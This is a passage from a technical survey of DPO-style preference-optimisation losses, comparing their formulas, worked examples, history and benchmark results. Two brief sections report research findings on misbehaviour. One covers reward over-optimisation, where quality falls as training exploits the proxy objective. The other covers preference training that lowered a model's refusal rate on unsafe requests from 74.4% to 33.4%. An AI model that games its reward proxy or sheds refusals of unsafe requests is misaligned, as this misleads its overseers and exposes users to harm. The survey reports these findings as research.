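A negative slope means the next update widens the gap between the two responses. At z = 5, where the pair is already well ordered, DPO's tiny update still widens the gap, the hinge loss makes no update, and the squared loss narrows the gap. Tang and colleagues repeated IPO's three-action experiment with all six losses. Policies trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses tended to put all the probability on the winning action, while those trained with the other three stayed closer to the reference policy.

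The losses differ even more at z = −5, where the pair is badly ordered or mislabelled. With the exponential loss, such a pair has 148 times the influence of a pair at zero. The Savage loss, like KTO, gives it almost no influence. The Savage loss is not convex, because its slope is steeper at 0 than at −5, so one of the paper's examples falls outside its definition. Later frameworks relaxed the convexity condition. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) allows any smooth function with a single valley and permits other increasing functions in place of the logarithm in the log-ratio. *DPO Unchained* (2025) starts from theories of human choice and does not require convexity.

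At the start of training the choice of f matters much less. All margins are then close to zero, where a smooth function looks like a parabola:

$$f(\beta\rho) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The term in ρ widens the gap, and the term in ρ² restrains it. The strength of the restraint depends on β times the ratio of f″(0) to |f′(0)|. That ratio is 1 for the square function and ½ for the logistic function. In IPO's notation β is 2τ, so DPO at β = 0.1 initially behaves like IPO at τ = 0.025, which has a target gap of 20. If β in DPO and τ in IPO are both set to 0.1, IPO's restraint is four times as strong as DPO's.

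Tang and colleagues then trained models to summarise text with each loss, using an 11-billion-parameter model as the judge. All six losses reached a similar best win rate at a similar KL divergence, with β at about 1 for the two squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test, with Google's PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally, and β mattered more than f. Both tests cover a single task. But the paper did not come from a rival group trying to play down IPO's advantage, since six of its ten authors were among IPO's seven inventors.

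### Freeing the score, the margin and the SFT term

GPO requires a log-ratio as the score and leaves out SFT terms. Even its version of SLiC differs from the published SLiC-HF, whose hinge compares plain log-probabilities without a reference model. Covering the other methods takes a looser formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - m\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

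Here s is the score, m is the target margin and λ is the weight of the SFT term. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula to list ten methods. Eight methods fit as follows, where z is everything inside f.

| Method | Score s(y) | f(z) | Margin m | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log-ratio | −log σ(z) | 0 | No |
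| R-DPO | β × log-ratio + α × length | −log σ(z) | 0 | No |
| IPO | Log-ratio | z² | 1/(2τ) | No |
| SLiC-HF | Log-probability | max(0, −z) | δ | Yes |
| RRHF | Average log-probability | max(0, −z) | 0 | Yes |
| CPO | β × log-probability | −log σ(z) | 0 | Yes |
| ORPO | Log-odds of the mean token probability | −log σ(z) | 0 | Yes |
| SimPO | β × average log-probability | −log σ(z) | γ | No |

R-DPO, from March 2024, adds α for every token to account for the part of a preference that is due to length, so that the policy is less likely to learn that part. Meng and colleagues print this term with a plus sign, but Yuan and colleagues print it with a minus sign, which would reverse the method's effect by strengthening the updates on pairs with a longer chosen response and so encouraging long answers.

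Meng and colleagues also call SimPO a special case of GPO. For this to hold, the reference model has to give every token the same probability, so that it cancels, and the score has to be averaged over tokens, which GPO doesn't do.

The formula has some predictive value. Both responses pass through the same network, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower the probability of a similar chosen response. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, a small DPO update makes the chosen response more probable only when the inner product of g_w and g_l is smaller than the squared length of g_w. An SFT term acts on the chosen response alone, which loosens this condition. Yuan and colleagues checked this on Reddit summaries with Mistral-7B. Chosen responses became more probable under SLiC-HF, RRHF and CPO, which have an SFT term,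 while both responses became less probable under DPO and R-DPO.

### One pair under every loss

Two losses can differ on whether a pair is in the right order. Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens, with a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model. The rejected response has 30 tokens, with a log-probability of −45 under the policy and −44 under the reference model. The table leaves out the SFT terms.

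| Method | Settings | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.554 |
| IPO | τ = 0.1 | 2 | −1 | (3 − 5)² = 4 |
| IPO, averaged over tokens | τ = 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 23.7 |
| SLiC-HF | δ = 1 | −40 | −45 | 0 |
| CPO | β = 0.1 | −4.0 | −4.5 | 0.474 |
| RRHF | None | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 0.5 | −4 | −3 | 1.70 |
| ORPO | None | −1.85 | −1.25 | 1.04 |
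| KTO | β = 0.1, z₀ = 0, both weights 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.450 and 0.475 |

The sizes of the losses can't be compared across methods, but the way each method ranks the two responses can. DPO uses the log-ratio, which is 3 higher for the chosen response because training has raised its probability and lowered that of the rejected one. DPO therefore treats the pair as correctly ranked. SimPO and ORPO use average log-probability, which is −2 per token for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one, so they treat the same pair as wrongly ranked. Meng and colleagues found that such disagreements are common on UltraFeedback. SLiC-HF and CPO use total log-probability, which is 5 higher for the chosen response, but only because that response is ten tokens shorter. As a result, SLiC-HF has nothing left to correct, and CPO's loss is lower than DPO's.

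The two IPO rows differ only in whether the code sums or averages over tokens. According to Yuan and colleagues, IPO's inventors later said that averaging improved its performance. Averaging also leaves this pair almost as far from its target as it was at the start of training, when the loss was 25.

### RainbowPO's seven components

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, tried to find out which parts of the formula improve a model. They divide the variants into seven components. Length normalisation, the loss curve, the margin and the SFT term have the same meaning as above. The other three are:

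- **Reference policy.** Methods can use the SFT model, no reference model, or a mixture, which is the group's own proposal. They interpret SimPO's γ as the contribution of an imaginary reference model that gives every chosen response the same lead per token. They then blend this model with the real one, using a weight α.
- **Contextual scaling.** This multiplies a pair's margin by a factor that shrinks when the reference model is uncertain about the next tokens.
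- **Rejection sampling.** This changes the data and leaves the loss alone. It selects responses so that the training pairs look more like the output of the optimal policy.

The mixture varies continuously with α, from SimPO at α = 0 to DPO with length normalisation at α = 1. With the group's settings of β = 10 and γ = 0.1, the pair above is ranked correctly at α = 1, with a margin of 1.3, and wrongly at α = 0, with a margin of −5.1. At α = 0.25, the value the group chose, the pair is ranked wrongly, with a margin of −3.5.

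The group trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes on pairs of its own responses, which a reward model had ranked. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B then judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the change in points, averaged over both judges and over win rates with and without length control.

| Component added | To DPO | To DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.8 | – |
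| Mixed reference policy | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Constant margin | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| IPO's squared loss | −1.7 | – |
| SFT term | – | −2.3 |

The −1.7 for the squared loss was calculated from the individual scores in the paper, which prints an average of −1.21. A single GPT-4 score has a standard error of about 0.8 points with length control and 1.5 without, so changes of less than a point mean little. Length normalisation helped, and the mixed reference policy helped when combined with it. The squared loss and the SFT term probably hurt.

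The final method, RainbowPO, combines length normalisation, the mixed reference policy and contextual scaling. With GPT-4 as judge, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, compared with 48.4% for SimPO and 43.7% for DPO. Removing length normalisation lowered the win rate by 6.0 points, removing contextual scaling by 3.1 and removing the mixed reference policy by 1.1. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the model without the mixed reference policy scored slightly higher. About one point of the improvement came from a change to the learning-rate schedule, which is not part of the loss. After a single pass over the data, RainbowPO and SimPO both scored 48%. The evidence is much better for length normalisation than for the full combination.

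Zhao and colleagues also found an overlap between ORPO and SimPO that earlier papers had missed. ORPO's preference loss is never higher than SimPO's loss with no margin and with β = 1/(1 − p), where p is the rejected response's mean token probability. They prove this for pairs the model ranks correctly, but it also holds for pairs it ranks incorrectly. On the worked pair, β is 1.29, ORPO's loss is 1.04 and SimPO's is 1.07. So apart from its SFT term, ORPO was already close to a version of SimPO with no margin, two months before SimPO appeared.

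### Why KTO does not fit

Yuan and colleagues include KTO in their table, but only by making f the identity function. The loss then splits into a separate term for each response, with no comparison between the two. Almost any loss that treats responses separately could be included this way.

KTO's reference point, z₀, also doesn't fit the formula. The program computes z₀ from the other examples in the batch, so KTO's loss depends on more than the pair itself. In the worked example, changing z₀ from 0 to 3 changes the losses from 0.450 and 0.475 to 0.525 and 0.401, even though the pair's probabilities stay the same. No fixed choice of s, m and f can reproduce this. KTO can also train on a single labelled response, as Ethayarajh and colleagues intended, but the formula is undefined without a second response to subtract.

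In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) classify methods by whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise and by the type of score it uses. Pairwise methods such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend on the difference between two scores, while pointwise methods raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's independently. They found that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses affected quality more than the choice of score did.

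### The unification of January 2026

Raheja and Pochhi make the broadest claim, that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO (an online reinforcement-learning method) are all special cases of one objective. That objective is Tang's formula under the name ΨPO, but their theorem matches only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF to it, which Tang and colleagues had already done two years earlier. They give KTO, SimPO and ORPO separate losses without deriving them from the general one.

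The paper works better as a classification than as a proof. It sorts methods by their model of preferences, how they restrain the policy and whether they train on fixed or newly generated data. The last distinction is useful because formulas for offline losses leave it out. Raheja and Pochhi also say that their scheme predicts how methods fail, but they contradict themselves about mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety. In the introduction they attribute it to a KL penalty that is too strong, but in a later table they attribute it to weak regularisation and recommend a stronger penalty.

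### How many losses the formula allows

A loss can use any of five scores (log-ratio, log-probability, the per-token average of each, and log-odds), any of the six functions in Tang's table, one of three kinds of margin (none, constant, or set separately for each pair), and an optional SFT term, which gives 180 combinations. Forty of these are duplicates, because adding a constant margin is the same as changing β in the hinge and both squared losses, and only multiplies the exponential loss by a constant. That leaves 140, before adding RainbowPO's mixed reference policy or contextual scaling.

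Each combination needs only a small change to DPO's code, and a program could search the whole set, but the formula can't be used to predict which combinations work well. RainbowPO's results suggest that testing the parts one at a time isn't enough, since the mixed reference policy didn't improve plain DPO but helped after length normalisation was added. Every combination therefore needs its own training runs, and any that beats DPO on a benchmark can become a paper.

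The formula is weaker evidence about how easy the early variants were to invent. IPO and KTO are each a special case of a broader framework, but their inventors had to build those frameworks themselves: ΨPO for IPO and human-aware losses for KTO. GPO appeared before SimPO, but it had no setting for averaging over tokens, which mattered most in SimPO's ablations. RRHF had used this averaging in 2023, and the general formulas added it later.

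Researchers have since derived new variants directly from the formulas. Yuan and colleagues used their analysis to propose two new algorithms, and *AMaPO* (2025) presents a margin-based framework and a new method. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (September 2026) combines length normalisation with margins that depend on the strength of each preference and a learned scale for each prompt.

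## What other variants appeared, and how often did groups find the same idea?

Researchers could have built any of the 140 combinations as a loss. In the eighteen months after DPO, they built some losses that fit the formula and others, like KTO, that do not. Many of these losses fix the same few faults in DPO, and several groups published nearly the same fix.

### From May 2023 to November 2024

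The table lists 19 variants by the date their first version became public, with exact days for DPO and the four best-known variants.

| First version | Method | Institutions | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2023 | DPO | Stanford | – |
| September 2023 | f-DPO | University of Chicago | Other divergences in place of KL |
| 18 October 2023 | IPO | Google DeepMind | Squared loss with a target |
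| November 2023 | Conservative DPO | Stanford | Assumes that some labels are wrong |
| December 2023 | ULMA | Ant Group | Single labelled responses |
| January 2024 | CPO | Johns Hopkins, Microsoft | No reference model |
| 2 February 2024 | KTO | Stanford, Contextual AI | Single labelled responses |
| February 2024 | NCA | Tsinghua University | Responses with numerical ratings |
| February 2024 | ODPO | ETH Zurich | Target margin set for each pair |
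| February 2024 | DPOP | Abacus.AI | Penalty if the chosen response loses probability |
| March 2024 | Robust DPO | Microsoft | Correction for a known share of wrong labels |
| 12 March 2024 | ORPO | KAIST | SFT and preference training in one stage |
| March 2024 | R-DPO | Stanford | Length term |
| April 2024 | BCO | Kakao Brain | Single labelled responses |
| 23 May 2024 | SimPO | Virginia, Princeton | Average log-probability as the score |
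| July 2024 | β-DPO | University of Science and Technology of China | β that changes from batch to batch |
| July 2024 | LN-DPO | Southern California, Microsoft | DPO with length normalisation |
| September 2024 | LD-DPO | Meituan | Less weight on the extra tokens of longer responses |
| October 2024 | α-DPO | University of Science and Technology of China | Target margin set for each pair |
| November 2024 | IOPO | Alibaba | Compares prompts as well as responses |

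Seven of the 19 appeared in February and March 2024, a few months after users had found data and settings that made DPO work well. DPO's inventors contributed to two, conservative DPO and R-DPO. The others came from university groups, large technology companies and start-ups on three continents.

The total number of variants depends on the counting rule. *A Comprehensive Survey of Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a table of 17 objectives, which it describes as partial. Eleven of these are variants if we exclude PPO, DPO itself, RRHF (which is older than DPO), and three methods that are not offline because they generate new responses between rounds of training (SPIN, OPTune and IRPO).

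The March 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues is much larger. Judging by its reference numbers, its diagram of the field contains 168 works, of which 74 concern the data, 49 how the policy learns, 20 constraints on the policy and 25 properties of the trained model. One work appears twice, and the total includes DPO itself and papers that only analyse it. About 60 methods, with perhaps ten borderline cases, have their own name and are described in the survey as changing the loss for fixed data. This count excludes methods that only filter, reorder or regenerate the training pairs. Most of the 60 are from 2024, and a few are from early 2025.

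### Length, wrong labels and a fixed β

DPO tends to make answers longer, because annotators and AI judges often prefer long ones. R-DPO goes back to the RLHF objective and subtracts α for every token from the reward. Repeating DPO's derivation with this change gives the margin

$$\beta\,(\text{log-ratio of } y_w - \text{log-ratio of } y_l) + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

If α = 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the margin starts at 1 instead of 0, which cuts the weight on the first update from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the preference. Xiao and colleagues mistakenly print the length term with a minus sign, as Yuan and colleagues did.

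LD-DPO addresses the same fault differently. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, it counts the first 200 tokens of each in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of the chosen response's last 100 tokens by a number between 0 and 1.

Wrong labels led to two losses that look alike and behave very differently. Both assume that a share ε of the pairs have their labels the wrong way round. If z is DPO's margin, the losses are

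$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO trains the policy to be only 1 − ε certain of each label. With ε = 0.1, its loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, and updates shrink any margin larger than that. Like IPO, it therefore has a finite target for the margin.

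Robust DPO instead corrects the bias from wrong labels, so that its loss, averaged over random label errors, equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean data. On a single pair, however, the loss has no lower limit. With ε = 0.1, its slope levels off at −0.125 as the margin grows, while DPO's slope shrinks towards zero. Robust DPO therefore pushes even harder than DPO towards the extreme margins that Azar and colleagues warned about, and it needs some other limit on training, such as early stopping.

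β-DPO addresses the choice of β, which DPO fixes for the whole dataset. It computes a new value for each batch:

$$\beta_i = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(M_i - M_0)\big]$$

M_i is the average margin in the batch, and M₀ is a typical margin. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose average margin is 1 above the typical value gets β = 0.16, and one that is 1 below gets β = 0.04. The policy can move further from the reference model on close pairs and less far on pairs it already separates widely. The method also filters out pairs with unusual margins so a few outliers can't determine β.

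### Falling probability of chosen responses

Many variants respond to the fact that the DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose the policy starts by giving the chosen response a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.20 and everything else 0.50, and training changes these to 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78. The log-ratio of the chosen response is then −0.41 and that of the rejected one is −2.30, so the gap between them has grown from 0 to 1.9 and the loss has fallen. But the 0.28 of probability that the two responses lost has gone to text that no annotator compared with either.

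One cause is the shape of the DPO loss, whose slope with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. Once the chosen response is ten times as probable as the rejected one, taking a little probability from the rejected response lowers the loss ten times as much as adding the same amount to the chosen one. In a 2024 analysis that Liu and colleagues summarise, Feng, Qin and colleagues found that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. The other cause is that similar responses share one network.

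Researchers call the effect likelihood displacement or likelihood collapse. Whether it does harm depends on which text becomes more probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that probability can shift to text with the opposite meaning. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", for example, can make "Yes" much more probable. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

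DPOP adds a penalty inside σ that applies only when the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$z_{\text{DPOP}} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \lambda\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, if the chosen response gains 5 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 5, DPOP's penalty is zero and its loss is 0.31, the same as DPO's. If the chosen response loses 5 and the rejected one loses 15, DPO's loss is still 0.31, but DPOP's is 1.70.

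Adding an SFT term is a simpler remedy. Pang and colleagues trained models to reason step by step and found that the log-probabilities of chosen answers barely rose under plain DPO but rose noticeably once they added an SFT term averaged over tokens. CPO had included an SFT term three months earlier, and RRHF and SLiC-HF had used one before DPO existed.

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be acceptable, because in many datasets other models wrote the responses and the policy may already write better ones. Anchored preference optimization, from August 2024, therefore has two versions. One raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while the other lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. Shi and colleagues also found that making completions more probable does not reliably improve the model and can make it worse. Training should therefore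 aim to control where the probability goes, and a rule that the chosen response must never lose any is only a rough substitute.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Even a large margin doesn't guarantee that the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures how often the policy does so, which is its ranking accuracy. It compares this with the ranking accuracy of an ideal policy, one that perfectly minimises the DPO or RLHF objective given the true share of people who prefer each response. The table shows results on AlpacaFarm, a public dataset with several annotators per pair. The ideal accuracy depends on β, so the table gives its median over a range of β values.

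| Model | Accuracy, total log-probability | Ideal | Accuracy, average log-probability | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The models fall short of the ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points. Accuracies below 50% in the second column probably reflect length, since chosen responses are usually longer, but averaging over tokens raises accuracy only to about 50%. Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with RLHF, so the problem is not specific to DPO.

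To see why, the researchers trained three small models with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how they ranked individual preference pairs. Of the pairs that Pythia-2.8B initially ranked wrongly, fewer than 10% had flipped to the right order by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the fall in the loss came from pairs the model already ranked correctly, as the gap between the two responses widened.

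A short theorem explains this. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability c higher than the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

At β = 0.1 and c = 8, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.37 before the order changes. At c = 50, which is not unusual for long responses of different lengths, it has to fall to 0.007. By then the weight on the pair's updates has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so training on the pair has almost stopped before the order changes. Extra SFT on the chosen responses doesn't solve this, because it hardly improved the reference models' rankings.

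Low ranking accuracy matters less for writing than these figures suggest, and the researchers do not recommend it as a measure of quality. They compared ranking accuracy with win rate on Pythia-2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses per model. Early in training, the two rose together. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, the win rate fell, while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving.

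### Over-optimisation under several losses

That decline in win rate is over-optimisation, and changing the loss does not remove it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using several values of β. Under all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. Many runs peaked before completing one pass over the data.

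The result casts doubt on variants that present a new loss function as a cure for overfitting. IPO's squared loss and SLiC's hinge both stop widening the margin at some point, but that evidently doesn't limit everything else that changes in the model. DPO's implied reward also generalises worse than a trained reward model. Xiao and colleagues cite a comparison in which it was less accurate by 3% on average, and by up to 7%, on data unlike the training set.

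### Which ideas did groups find independently?

Learning from single labelled responses is the strongest case of independent discovery. The first version of ULMA appeared in December 2023, the same month Contextual AI announced KTO in a blog post and two months before the KTO paper, so neither group had time to build on the other's work. They also started from different ideas. ULMA uses the ordinary SFT loss on good responses and a DPO-like loss on bad ones, while KTO came from prospect theory.

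NCA followed within a week of the KTO paper. It comes from noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical method that trains a model to tell real samples from noise, and it uses numerical ratings where KTO uses labels. The timing and derivation suggest a third separate route, although its authors could have read the December post. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, describe BCO as building on KTO's concepts, and it appeared four months after the announcement. Its new contribution was the proof linking a good-or-bad classifier to the DPO loss.

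Target margins have a longer history. Before DPO was public, SLiC-HF required the chosen response to lead by a fixed amount, δ, and classifiers with margins are decades older. IPO's target came from its derivation from win rates. ODPO made the target depend on how much better the chosen response is, so a pair rated 5 and 1 needs a wider gap than a pair rated 5 and 4. SimPO then returned to a single constant. The SimPO paper's list of nine losses includes SLiC-HF and IPO, so Meng and colleagues knew of both earlier targets.

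The same list includes RRHF and ORPO, which both averaged log-probabilities over tokens before SimPO did. RRHF did so in April 2023, and PRO, a method for ranked lists, did so that summer. Liu and colleagues credit RRHF and SimPO together as the first to use length normalisation, although RRHF came thirteen months earlier. SimPO's contribution was to combine two known parts, remove the reference model and the SFT term, and show by ablation which part mattered. LN-DPO borrowed more directly. Liu and colleagues call its normalisation SimPO-like, and the SimPO paper had tested DPO with length normalisation as an ablation two months before LN-DPO appeared.

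Less famous ideas also recurred. In May 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* introduced a version of DPO that multiplies the reference model's part of the margin by a constant between 0 and 2. The paper acknowledges a similar loss from Chennakesavalu and colleagues, who had released theirs the same month to search for molecules with desired chemical properties. RainbowPO's mixed reference policy later adjusted the same quantity. Two groups in different fields added the same constant within weeks of each other, as one would expect if the next step was obvious from the formula.

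LD-DPO also overlaps with a later method. It applies a multiplier to the tokens beyond the length of the shorter response, and when that multiplier is zero, the loss ignores them. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* proposed the same truncation in 2025 for a different reason. It changed the data instead of the loss, but the policy receives the same updates.

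In these cases, groups often found the same small change independently, but rarely the same whole method. Most of the overlap between the better-known variants comes from borrowing, much of it openly acknowledged. No other method in the table closely matches KTO's use of prospect theory or IPO's derivation from win rates, though other groups arrived at parts of the resulting losses.

### Reused names

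New methods arrived faster than new names. Many of these names appear in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

| Name | Methods |
|---|---|
| CPO | Contrastive, chain of, and controllable preference optimization |
| SPO | Sequential, self-play and soft preference optimization |
| APO | Accelerated and anchored preference optimization |
| ADPO | Active and adversarial DPO |
| GDPO | Group distributional preference optimization and GFlowNet-DPO |
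| IPO | Identity and implicit preference optimization |

The names of two methods can also differ only in capital letters or hyphens. rDPO is the robust version for wrong labels, RDPO trains on written reasons for each preference, and R-DPO corrects for length. Such names can confuse even specialists. Liu and colleagues credit a comparison of fixed and moving reference models to M-DPO, a method for conversations with several turns, but cite mDPO, a method for models that process images.

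The two methods called GDPO have little in common. The group version, by Yao and colleagues, first predicts how beliefs are distributed among groups of people, then trains responses for each belief to preserve minority views. GFlowNet-DPO aims for varied answers and takes its training method from GFlowNets, which are models that sample in proportion to reward.

The second IPO isn't a new loss at all. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, use a language model to label its own training pairs. They show it a prompt and a response, ask whether the response is suitable, and compute

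$$p'_{\text{yes}} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Among several responses to a prompt, the one with the highest value becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. Ordinary DPO does the rest. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with known preferences, Mistral-7B-Instruct picked the better response 78% of the time by this method and 17% of the time when it gave each response a score out of five. The second figure is far below chance because the model often gave both responses the same score, and a tie counted as a failure.

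Shared names are weak evidence of shared ideas. Only 26 three-letter names end in "PO", so some of the 60 methods were bound to share a name. Shared names also make the literature harder to search, which makes accidental repetition more likely.

### Variants in 2025 and 2026

New variants were still appearing more than two years after DPO. In October 2025, Wang, Ali and colleagues published *A-IPO*, which extends DPO, despite its name. They train a separate module to infer what a user wants from the prompt, with help from facts retrieved from Wikipedia, and give the result to the policy. They also add a reward for responses that match the inferred intention, and report win rates up to 24.8 points higher than existing methods on a benchmark they built themselves.

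The added reward probably contributes little to this improvement, and the extra information in the prompt is a more likely source. In the printed loss, the reward is outside the logistic function and depends only on the two fixed responses and the inferred intention, so it doesn't affect the policy's updates. Moving it inside wouldn't help either, because it would then work like R-DPO's length term, and the policy would learn *less* from pairs in which the chosen response matches the intention better.

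By 2026 several groups were trying to remove the work of choosing SimPO's γ. RMiPO, which Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, released in April, sets the target separately for each pair. It measures how much the prompt raises the log-probability of each response compared with the same response on its own. This is meant to discount bland replies that are probable after any prompt. If Δ is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's, the target is

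$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\, e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}$$

With limits of 0.4 and 1.6, the target is 1.6 when Δ is zero or negative, 0.84 when Δ is 1 and 0.46 when Δ is 3. Pairs that the policy already distinguishes well therefore get a smaller target. ODPO instead gives larger targets to pairs with a clearer difference, but it measures that difference by the annotators' ratings.

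Liao and colleagues justify adapting γ rather than β by arguing that β only scales the updates and doesn't change where training ends. That is wrong for their own loss, in which β also affects how much each pair counts, as it does in SimPO. They also present as an insight that DPO's reference model acts as a separate margin for each pair, but *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had split the loss this way two years earlier. ξ-DPO followed RMiPO by a month, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* came in September.

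## Do the variants beat DPO when all are tuned?

The papers that introduced KTO, ORPO and SimPO each report results in which their method beats DPO. Later comparisons by other groups mostly found ties. When researchers tune every method on the same model and data, DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO usually finish within a point or two of each other. Their order changes with the benchmark and the model, though SimPO has the strongest case for a real advantage over DPO.

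### SimPO's comparison table

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with nine losses in the two setups from SimPO's ablations. The Base setup starts with SFT on public data, and the Instruct setup starts from a released chat model. The table shows six of the losses. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
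|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 / 8.0 | 27.3 / 16.1 | 17.6 / 17.2 | 41.1 / 33.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

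On AlpacaEval 2, DPO beats IPO, KTO and ORPO in all four setups, by 0.4 to 11.8 points. SimPO beats DPO in all four, and R-DPO beats it in three. Meng and colleagues conclude that many variants have no advantage over standard DPO.

Some rankings change on Arena-Hard, where KTO and ORPO beat DPO on Mistral-Instruct and IPO beats it on Llama-3-Base. CPO has the highest Arena-Hard score on Mistral-Instruct, 22.6%, though it trails DPO on AlpacaEval 2. CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard as used here does not correct for length.

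The same models rank differently again on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with fixed answers. On average across the six, KTO and ORPO each beat DPO in three of the four setups, while SimPO beats it in only one, by 0.1 points. On Mistral-Base the averages are 63.4 for KTO, 62.8 for ORPO, 59.3 for SimPO and 59.2 for DPO. Most of the gap between KTO and DPO comes from the GSM8K mathematics problems, of which KTO solved 38.5% and DPO 21.8%. A researcher could therefore rank KTO, ORPO or SimPO above DPO just by choosing the benchmark.

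### Why the original papers disagree

The KTO and SimPO papers report almost the same experiment but rank DPO and KTO in opposite order. Both started from Mistral-7B after SFT on public chat data, trained it on UltraFeedback and measured the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In the KTO paper, the starting model scored 6.4%, DPO raised this to 7.8% and KTO to 12.5%. In the SimPO paper, the starting model scored 6.2%, DPO raised this to 12.5% and KTO to 9.1%.

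The most likely explanation is that each group got weaker results from a method it had not invented. The KTO paper gives one DPO result for this test and reports no search as wide as Meng and colleagues' 12 combinations of settings. Meng and colleagues trained KTO with a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) from the one its inventors used. KTO did beat DPO on GSM8K in both papers, by 13.5 points in one and 16.8 in the other. In Meng and colleagues' tests of other models, though, that lead almost vanished on Llama-3-Base and reversed on Mistral-Instruct.

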